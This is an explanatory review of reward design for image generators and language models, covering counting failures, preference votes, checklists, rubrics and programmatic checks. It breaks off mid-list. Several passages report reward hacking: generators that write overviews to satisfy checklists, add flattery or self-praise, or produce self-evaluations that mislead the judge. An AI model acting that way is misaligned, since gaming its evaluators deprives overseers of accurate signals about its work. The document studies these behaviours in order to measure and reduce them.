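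Yue and Vance studied how five open generators fail when asked for more than ten objects. They fixed the starting noise and changed only the number in the prompt, then had people count the objects. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the image pairs whose counts differed. For requests between 12 and 25, this fell to 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev, where 50% would mean the number had no consistent effect. Two newer generators, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, still followed the number loosely, at 73% and 78%.

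Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium seems to lack a connection between a large number in the prompt and the number of objects it draws. It does retain information about the number when it encodes the prompt. Using one of its text encodings, a simple linear model could identify the greater of two large numbers 89% of the time. The generator can also draw crowds. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid of the right number of objects, people found exactly that number in 59% of the images, compared with 4% when the prompt alone gave the number.

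Neither kind of reward built that connection. On requests for 10 to 30 objects, the detector-trained and PickScore-trained versions each improved by only about one percentage point. This doesn't show that feedback can't work, because the detector-trained version was trained only on two to four objects. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues found that training on two to four objects raised accuracy on requests for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, so the improvement does extend a little beyond the numbers used in training.

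Yue and Vance's attempt to teach large numbers directly is more discouraging. They fine-tuned the generator on 1,653 of its own images of 12 to 30 objects, with the detected count in each prompt. It learned to produce up to about twelve objects, the most common number in the training images. When asked for more, it followed the request no better than a version trained with shuffled counts, as judged by people counting the objects. They tried only one method, without reinforcement learning, on a fairly small dataset. Still, correct labels were apparently not enough, which suggests that the generator is part of the problem.

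Reinforcement learning on prompts that ask for large numbers of objects would have some successes to reinforce. If 4% of images are exactly right and this rate is the same for every prompt, a group of 24 has about a 62% chance of containing at least one correct image. Recognising a correct image would be harder, because detectors are unreliable with crowds and people have trouble too. When Yue and Vance asked two people to click on every object in the same generated image, the two counts agreed in only 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the study.

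## A reward built from five million image votes and rubrics

The image preference scores described so far were trained on at most 1.4 million comparisons, which was perhaps too few. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena and a similar site for images. They combined its score with scores from two checklists and used the total to train two strong generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

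### The votes and the checklists

Visitors cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing images from more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, Ban and colleagues fitted a reward model to the votes with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. Each vote records only an overall preference. The site's users often write long prompts. The median prompt in the generator's training set produced 17 yes/no questions, and few voters can have checked that many details.

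The generator trained on 10,000 of these prompts. Gemini 3 Pro turned them into 182,230 questions about what each image should contain, including objects, colours, counts and spatial relations. During training, a judge model answered the questions for every image, and the share of yes answers was the faithfulness reward. A question about an object's colour or position counted as a no if the object was missing.

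Most of these questions test whether something is present. If a prompt asks for a cup and a plate, an image that adds a vase of flowers can still get full marks. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist of 26,213 constraint questions about unwanted additions, such as objects in a background that should be plain. An exact number involves both concerns, since "three apples" requires three apples and no fourth.

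Users often welcome additions, though. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" probably won't mind some scenery, while someone who asks for a "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" will. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to the 3,140 strict ones. Neutral prompts also have questions about any explicit restrictions, but the answers don't affect the reward. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time. Of the 122 prompts they considered strict, the model had failed to label 22 as strict.

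### Combining the scores

The three scores have different scales. Ban and colleagues standardise each one by subtracting its average over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. The total reward is then

R = p* + f + g × c

where p* is the preference score after any veto, f is the faithfulness score and c is the constraint score. The gate g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. All three scores have equal weight. As in GRPO, training compares each total with the average for its group, here 24 images of the same prompt. Another developer also divides its reward by subject: Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe separate parts for faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits.

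The veto came out of an inspection of 205 failures by a generator trained without it. Two faults kept recurring. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. For a second training run, the researchers had the judge model look for both. It checks for garbled text in the image alone, but it checks for photorealism by comparing the image with the original generator's image for the same prompt. If it finds either fault,

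p* = p − max(p, 0)

so a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative one stays as it is. Otherwise p* = p.

One of the failures came from a prompt that asked for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, for which the generator produced something close to a photograph. Suppose it had made two images with these invented scores, and that the constraint reward doesn't apply:

| | Photorealistic image | Storybook image |
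|---|---|---|
| Preference (p) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Faithfulness (f) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total without the veto | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Total with the veto | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The veto reverses the order, but it only removes what the photorealistic image gained from its looks. A duller storybook image with a preference score of −0.6 and a faithfulness score of 0.5 would total −0.1 and still lose to the photorealistic one.

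Passing the check adds nothing to an image's reward, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. This seems to matter, because the trained generator's images won 63.5% of comparisons with the original generator's with the veto, but 52.6% when Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' results to the total as another score.

Neither detector checks counts. An image with a wrong count usually fails one question out of about 18, which lowers its faithfulness by 0.056. If faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch (an invented figure), the standardised score falls by 0.28, which a small gain in attractiveness can offset. A veto on miscounted images would deny them any credit for attractiveness, but Ban and colleagues didn't try one.

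### What each reward does on its own

Ban and colleagues ran each recipe twice, once with their own reward model, trained on Arena votes, and once with PickScore. For each of 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the better image overall, the trained generator's or the original FLUX.2-dev's. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. The table shows the trained generator's win rate, where 0.5 means no improvement.

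| Reward | Arena votes, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena votes, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| With gated constraints | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| With gated constraints and veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |

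Training on preference alone led to generic decoration and sometimes left out things requested in the prompt. Training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and lost requested styles and scenery.

The two together recovered the requested content but also encouraged the generator to add things the prompt hadn't asked for. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A wooden horse is presumably easier for a judge model to recognise than one made of steam. Applying the constraint reward to every prompt removed some of these extras, but it also turned harmless backgrounds plain white, and the win rate with Arena votes was 0.605 instead of 0.642.

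Adding faithfulness to preference improved results in all four columns, by 2 to 14 points. The evidence for the gated constraints is weaker. With Arena votes, they added 5.3 points according to Gemini but only 0.4 according to GPT-5.4. With PickScore, they added 0.4 points according to Gemini and 7.4 according to GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose only from 0.556 to 0.563. The veto made little difference to the win rate, but averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without it gave the best result in every column, including 0.660 for Arena votes and Gemini.

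On Ideogram 4, preference alone did much more damage. The model's win rate, as judged by Gemini, was 0.266 with Arena votes and 0.334 with PickScore. Adding faithfulness raised these to 0.401 and 0.524, and the gated constraints raised them to 0.553 and 0.537. All the Ideogram runs, even the "preference only" ones, also rewarded correctly rendered text, because training had otherwise harmed it. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in the best of these generators and didn't use the veto there.

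Other rewards have similar weaknesses. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. Training on HPS, a human-preference score, led to garish colours and less accurate compositions. When the reward came from the object detector Grounding DINO, the generator produced simple scenes in which objects were often duplicated or distorted. Using both rewards reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

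Hong and colleagues also tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing visible flaws. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202. This casts some doubt on the earlier suggestion that certain preference scores improve counting because miscounted objects often look malformed. ImageReward was the best of the existing rewards at spotting flaws, at 68%, yet it hadn't improved counting in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. PickScore had improved counting there, but Hong and colleagues didn't include it in their test.

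### Whether more votes would teach constraints

Ban and colleagues saved their reward model at several points during its training and used each version to train FLUX.2-dev.

| Votes seen by the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 0.642 |

This is weaker support than it appears for the hopeful reading discussed earlier, that enough votes eventually reveal even a rarely checked constraint, because every one of these runs also included the faithfulness and gated constraint rewards. The checklists provided information about constraints throughout, and the extra votes may have added only information about what people find attractive. More attractive images would also raise the win rate, because it measures overall preference.

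The runs without checklists suggest that votes alone are not enough. All 5.6 million votes, the largest collection in any of these experiments, gave a win rate of 0.507, whereas 100,000 votes and the checklists gave 0.607. When Gemini judged faithfulness separately, the generator trained only on Arena votes lost to the original more often than it won, and it got worse as training went on, although its images remained at least as attractive. PickScore alone also reduced faithfulness.

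It is harder to tell which step failed. The voters may not have checked, or the reward model may not have learned what they noticed. Ban and colleagues favour a third explanation, that a single score lets gains in attractiveness offset missing content. In that case the reward model might represent the content reasonably well and still train the generator badly. Testing the reward model on MJ-Bench's counting pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

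The researchers also did not train on preference alone with the smaller sets of votes. Those runs would have shown whether faithfulness suffers less with more votes, as we would expect on the hopeful reading. Even if it does, the improvement could be slow. Arena took almost 14 months to collect these votes, so collecting ten times as many would take more than a decade at the same rate.

### Direct evidence on faithfulness

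*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, measured faithfulness more directly. It used 310 long prompts from the same site, with about 31 questions each, and reported the share of questions that a judge model answered yes. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with several preference rewards, and also with PickScore plus a faithfulness checklist. The table gives the results as percentages.

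| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| HPSv3 | 28.1 | 46.8 |
| ImageReward | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| PickScore | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Four preference rewards | 32.2 | 46.1 |
| PickScore and checklist | 40.5 | 52.9 |

Preference rewards changed faithfulness by between −4.7 and +2.5 points, and only PickScore raised it clearly on both generators. The checklist raised it by about eight points. Combining four preference rewards didn't help, even though one was also meant to cover faithfulness. The researchers also selected the best images by checklist and PickScore and fine-tuned on those alone. This reached 35.1% and 49.2%, less than reinforcement learning with the same two signals. For audio, training only on correct clips had likewise helped less than DPO.

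PickScore had a large effect on counting in the previous section but has only a small effect here. The tests are very different, since GenEval's prompts name one or two kinds of object, whereas these prompts average about 2,500 characters. Counts are also only a small part of the checklist, so a generator could improve at counting without changing these percentages much.

The judge model's errors limit what the percentages can show. One person answered 1,810 such questions by hand, and the judges used for training and testing agreed with that person 91.9% and 93.0% of the time. But most of the right answers were yes. When the person answered no, indicating a violation, the two judges said yes 15% to 19% of the time.

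Counting seems to be one difficulty. A prompt for a portrait of the Hindu god Vishnu specified eight arms, four on each side. The training judge answered that the image had exactly eight. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers used for testing, answered that it didn't, but when asked each question separately, it also answered that there were four arms on the left and four on the right.

### What the win rates measure

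A generator can have a higher overall win rate without being more faithful. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues compared two ways of adding PickScore to the checklist. Standardising each score before adding them won 51.3% of overall comparisons against adding the raw scores, but the raw sum won 57.2% on faithfulness. Replacing PickScore with a second checklist about appearance also won on faithfulness, with 60.3% of comparisons, but narrowly lost overall. The faithfulness figures are rough because the researchers extracted those verdicts by searching the judge's written reasoning for keywords, which failed for 30% to 40% of comparisons. They chose the standardised version because it won overall, and the October recipe also standardises its scores.

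The judge's overall preferences also differ somewhat from people's. Its instructions come from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with experts' choices 75% to 80% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. Preference reward models do worse on the benchmark's image pairs, where *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 58.6% for PickScore and 60.2% for HPSv3. When people judged images from the June experiments, they preferred the generator trained with the checklist to the untrained one 55.9% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Gemini. The trained generator's margin against five of its six rivals was smaller when people judged than when Gemini did, possibly because Gemini gives more weight to following the prompt.

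The October paper has a stronger test of what people like, because Arena put the trained generators on its live site. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,202 after the full procedure, including weight averaging. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which means winning about 53%. The gain for FLUX.2-dev depends somewhat on the starting point, since OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) lists the public version at 1,150 points in February.

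These ratings confirm that visitors prefer the new images, but not how much the checklists contributed, because no generator trained on preference alone was included. The visitors also come from the same population whose votes trained the reward model, so the preference reward was meant to produce images they like.

Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Their confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way, reflect the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. The team also picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which it reports the win rates. Nobody checked the 182,230 faithfulness questions for mistakes, and a question that misstates the requested number would reward the wrong count every time its prompt came up. The paper doesn't report how often the trained generators draw the right number of objects, although GenEval would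 have measured that without new annotation.

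## Checklists against reward models in language models

Programs can check many constraints on text exactly, so testing whether a reward model detects violations is easier for text than for images. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on six skills, including precise instruction following.

### How well reward models detect broken constraints

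This part of the benchmark has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each one, such as answering without the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji. They then collected four responses to each prompt, only one of which meets the constraint according to a program. A reward model passes if it gives that response the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. All four responses come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. The researchers also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the correct response worse, and they dropped constraints that tend to ruin the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

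The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Focus" means recognising the response that answers the question rather than a slightly different one.

| Model | Precise instructions | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
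| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |

Precise instructions were the weakest category for all 21 leading models the paper lists. We can compare these figures with the image tests, where guessing gives 50%, by extending the Bradley–Terry model to four options. A model that picks the correct response out of four 40.3% of the time would then prefer it to any one incorrect response about 67% of the time. Su and colleagues' preference-only reward model did about as well on pairs of images that differed in number.

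Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models themselves. The best version for each combination of starting model and data scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on precise instructions. Size didn't help, since a model with 70 billion parameters got 41.9% and one with 8 billion got 44.4%. More data didn't clearly help either. Adding 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets to 270,000 judgements by GPT-4o raised the average over all six skills, but left precise instructions at about 45% for the Llama 8B model. With only 160 prompts, differences of a few points mean little. A small reward model can do much better, since the one at the top of the table scored 66.3%, but we can't tell from that score whether it learned this from overall preferences or from pairs that targeted constraints.

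*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even this score overstates how well reward models judge constraints. It contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and people or programs judged every constraint separately. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was again the best of the dedicated reward models, but its Kendall's tau, the measure also used for the order of sounds, was only 0.13, or roughly 57% of pairs ordered correctly. It may do worse here because two responses can differ in just one of five or six constraints, whereas *RewardBench 2* adds a single conspicuous constraint.

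General language models did better, particularly when they judged one constraint at a time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.51 when comparing whole responses and 0.57 with a checklist. With checklists, GLM-4.6 improved from 0.27 to 0.42, and the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.05 to 0.18. People using the same checklists scored 0.76. The checklists had been corrected by hand, so these results show how well models answer the questions but not how well they write them.

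### From flawed responses to a score

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether checklists also make better training signals. They had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Viswanathan and colleagues preferred to build checklists from flawed responses, though they also tried asking a model to split the instruction into requirements. Four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, first answer the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their answers and lists the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. In the café example, if a small model apologized needlessly, the larger model might add a question about apologies that it would have left out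 if it had only restated the request.

In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the checklists based on flawed responses 56% of the time and the direct ones 38%. The main difference was that questions in the checklists based on flawed responses more often covered only one thing. Training with these checklists also raised the generator's score on FollowBench, a test described below, by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the direct ones.

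To build training pairs, the generator writes two responses to each prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then acts as the judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 on each question. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the judge's score. If a simple program can test the requirement exactly, a language model writes one, and its verdict counts as 0 or 100. The score for that question is the average of the program's verdict and the judge's score. The total for the response is

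total = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

One WildChat user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". The checklist asks whether the text contains the word, with a weight of 100, and whether it is coherent and grammatical, with a weight of 75. Suppose that for one response the program finds the word and the judge gives 96 for the first question, which makes 98 on average, and that the judge gives 80 for the second. These scores are invented, but the weights are real. The total is

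(100 × 98 + 75 × 80) / 175 = 90.3

Suppose another response lacks the word, but the judge overlooks this and gives it the same scores. The program's zero lowers the first score to 48 and the total to 61.7. Without the program, both responses would get 89.1.

Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on any one question. They label the response with the higher total score as preferred and train the generator on these pairs with DPO. A wrong count can therefore bring a pair into the training data without deciding which response is preferred. Choosing pairs by the difference in their total scores worked about equally well, so the exact filter seems to matter little.

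### The same generator with different labels

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on pairs labelled in other ways. Two sets of labels came from reward models, ArmoRM and the Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in the table above. Another set came from the same judge as before, which again gave each response 25 scores, but for the response as a whole.

Three of the benchmarks test whether responses meet constraints. IFEval checks this with programs. InFoBench breaks instructions into separate requirements and reports the share that responses meet. The FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint in the prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's response over one from GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

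| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved all five results, and nothing else did. (The Skywork figure for IFEval is probably a misprint, since the four scores behind it average 76.4, but that is still a decline.)

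The comparison with the judge's overall score is the most informative, because both methods use the same judge. Without a checklist, training on the judge's labels made the generator worse on all three tests of constraints. This fits the results in *IF-RewardBench*, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could barely rank whole responses but did somewhat better with a list of constraints. In the audio experiments, the generator also improved more when the judge answered separate questions than when the same judge wrote captions. The difference between the checklist and the overall score isn't entirely due to the questions, because the checklist scores also include the programs' results.

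The comparison also helps to rule out model family as the explanation for the checklist judge's advantage. Malik and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, reward models work much better if they start from the same family of models as the generator. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with some of the best *RewardBench 2* scores, raised this average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Reward models from the generator's own line raised it to about 60, even when their benchmark scores were much lower. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist judge and generator are both Qwen models, while Skywork and ArmoRM come from other families. But the judge that gave overall scores was also Qwen, and it did no better than the reward models on constraints.

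### The case for reward models

The advantage of checklists is uneven. They raised the IFEval average by only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that slight differences on this test are probably noise. On the test's strictest measure, which requires a response to meet every instruction exactly as written, the score rose from 72.5% to 72.6%.

Skywork's labels lowered that strict score to 68.0% but raised the loose score, which is measured after slightly cleaning up the responses, from 75.0% to 75.8%. This suggests that the generator still followed most instructions but had learned to present its responses in ways that failed the literal checks, such as adding extra formatting. Results on FollowBench were also mixed. With Skywork's labels, success fell from 87.4% to 79.6% at the easiest level, which adds one constraint, but rose from 54.4% to 56.5% at the hardest, which adds five.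 Checklists reached 61.8% at the hardest level.

Both reward models also helped on InFoBench, where ArmoRM came within a point of the checklists. On FollowBench, both slightly raised the score for format and lowered the score for content. This contradicts the idea that reward models can teach requirements about content but not about format, which the InFoBench results might suggest because that benchmark is more open-ended than IFEval.

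On AlpacaEval, Skywork's labels raised the win rate by 11.3 points, compared with 2.7 for checklists, and the lead remained after a correction for length. This is unsurprising, since Skywork was trained to predict overall preferences, which AlpacaEval measures. A developer who mainly wants users to like the responses might reasonably choose the reward model. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, although they do favour checklists for following constraints.

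The advantage of checklists also depends on the model being trained. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, checklists raised its FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8%.

### Better predictions, worse lessons

Reward models are better than checklists at predicting which response people prefer. On the original RewardBench, Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat questions, 93.0% on safety and 98.1% on reasoning, while checklist-based scores reached 80.7%, 71.4% and 88.5%. Yet models trained on Skywork's labels learned constraints less well than those trained on checklist labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

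This is less surprising for constraints, because a model can do well on RewardBench's chat, safety and reasoning tests without noticing that a required emoji is missing. The same Skywork model's 40.3% on precise instructions is a better guide to what it could teach. Nobody seems to have measured how Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist scores do on that test.

Selecting training pairs by reward model scores may add to the problem. Viswanathan and colleagues show two good sentences containing the word "dense". Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Both methods keep the pairs with the largest score differences, so selection by reward model would probably keep this pair and selection by checklist would discard it. A generator trained on many such pairs would learn which sentences Skywork scores higher and nothing about constraints. The paper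 gives only a few examples, so it is unclear how common such pairs are.

The judge's overall scores had the opposite fault, giving 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of several languages. Skywork did better, scoring the translation 25.5 and the jumble 0. The checklist judge also gave the jumble 0 when asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation. However, the program that checked the language gave the jumble 100.

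### What the programs added

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained versions using only the judge's scores and versions using only the programs. The table shows the percentage of FollowBench responses that met every constraint, overall and for four types of constraint.

| Scoring | All | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
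| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Judge and programs | 75.3 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Removing the programs raised the format score from 64.0% to 68.7% and lowered the content score from 66.4% to 55.2%, even though programs should help most with format, which is what they can check. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this result, and it may be partly chance. The percentages are consistent with 150 format prompts and 125 content prompts, in which case the scores changed by 7 and 14 prompts. The first change is well within the noise, and the second is borderline.

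Programs also had limited influence in this design. The model was told to write a program only when it was certain the code would be exact, and to leave the requirement to the judge about 95% of the time. Even when there was a program, its result made up only half of the score. For the generator that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the programs raised the FollowBench result from 51.7% to 55.3%. So most of the benefit of checklists here seems to come from asking the judge separate questions. A later section covers training on programs alone.

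### Later ways of writing and weighting rubrics

Viswanathan and colleagues trained on a fixed set of response pairs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used rubrics in GRPO, where the generator keeps producing new responses for the judge to score, on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually after reading a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

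One experiment compared several training rewards on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations using doctors' rubrics. Training on a judge's single overall rating scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%, and rubrics written with them scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. In the main experiments, a fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. None of the comparisons involved a reward model trained on preferences, and few of the criteria were structural, so these results support using specific criteria over general ones but provide little evidence about counting or order.

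The best method in *Rubrics as Rewards* had the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate answers. Perhaps showing the judge the criteria matters more than having it answer them one by one. A single rating has a drawback for structural constraints, because the judge decides how much a fourth list item matters.

Explicit weights leave the judge less room to decide how much each item matters. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives each hard rule a weight of 3 and each general principle a weight of 1. *Skill-RM* (2026) checks hard requirements before style and supplements the judge with Python checks. But Gunjal and colleagues found that weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

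The distinction between hard rules and principles comes from *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which generates rubrics by showing a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asking what separates them. It keeps a rubric only if a judge following it chooses the response labeled as preferred. This filter could discard the constraints that raters overlook. If the café's raters had chosen the four-item draft, a judge following a rubric that required three items might choose the other draft, and the rubric would be removed. The risk is smaller for one of the paper's datasets, Synthetic-IF, because programs determine which responses are correct.

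Their results on the precise-instruction test are still encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 13.2% of the items right without a rubric and 42.5% with one written by GPT-4.1 mini. Guessing would probably score below 25% in this version, because the judge compares two responses at a time and the correct one has to beat three others. But a rubric isn't enough if the model is too weak. Qwen3-8B scored only 8.1% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, while a version trained to do both reached 34.4%.

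### How generators game a checklist

In Viswanathan and colleagues' first experiments, the generator sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. This is plausibly reward hacking, because an overview can touch on every topic in the checklist without doing what the user asked. The researchers added the same question to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight: does the response address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and suit the context?

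Invented scores show how this helps. Suppose a checklist has five equally weighted questions, and an overview scores 90 on each while a real answer scores 85, so the overview wins. Adding the universal question at the same weight, with the overview scoring 10 on it and the answer 95, changes the averages to 76.7 and 86.7, so the answer wins. Each extra ordinary question reduces the universal question's share of the score, and with more than 17 of them the overview would win again.

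*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a team that overlaps with Gunjal and colleagues', studied such problems in more detail. It trained generators on medical and scientific rubrics and had three stronger judges recheck the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising, but so did the share of undeserved credit. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly satisfied, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Performance on HealthBench peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected medical criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and evaluation, so their results may also include some undeserved credit.

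In 36% of the cases of undeserved credit, a criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit when only some were present. This is a good reason to ask about the café's thanks and its list of changes in separate questions. In about 3% of cases, the criterion asked for a specific number of items and the judge accepted fewer. That share may be small because few medical criteria specify a number, so it doesn't show that judges count well.

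An accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. The strong judges preferred the medical generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained generator's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% for leaving something out or being correct. The researchers suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, although they didn't test this by changing the rubrics.

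As with the image checklists, a question about a number also has to rule out extra items, so the café's checklist should specify "exactly three" changes.

Generators can also produce text that sways the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the common exploits. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a generator on rubrics for following instructions. Its responses came to include long self-evaluations that misled the judge, and the researchers added criteria against them. These self-evaluations resemble the unneeded proof of success that Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

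*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make gaming harder by randomly omitting some criteria at each training step, so that a response written to a fixed template earns a less predictable reward. The count would sometimes be omitted, which seems a real drawback if it is the only criterion about structure.

*LIFT* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, where the reward checks constraints but not whether the response does the task. If the café's owner rewarded only the number of list items, a reply with three irrelevant items would get full marks. *LIFT*'s training data adds questions about content, and the researchers found that training on it led to less reward hacking than an earlier dataset that rewards only the constraints.

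## Programs that check counts, words and format in text

Viswanathan and colleagues used programs for only a small part of their checklist score. Pyatkin and colleagues used programs for the whole score, with no rater or reward model.

### What the programs check

IFEval has 541 prompts, built from 25 constraint templates such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. Each template comes with a short program that checks whether a response meets the constraint. By mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 templates, so they wrote 58 new ones for a test called IFBench.

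Most of the new templates are structural constraints, such as including exactly N numbers in the response or starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. The researchers attached these constraints to 300 real requests from WildChat users, and people checked that each pairing made sense. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 templates, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. IFEval therefore tests constraints that the generator was trained on, while IFBench tests new ones.

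One IFTrain template asks for three paragraphs, separated by a line of asterisks, with a fixed number of sentences in each paragraph and a fixed number of words in each sentence. If the prompt asks for two sentences of eight words, a checker could work like this:

1. Split the response at each line of asterisks. If this doesn't give exactly three pieces, return 0.
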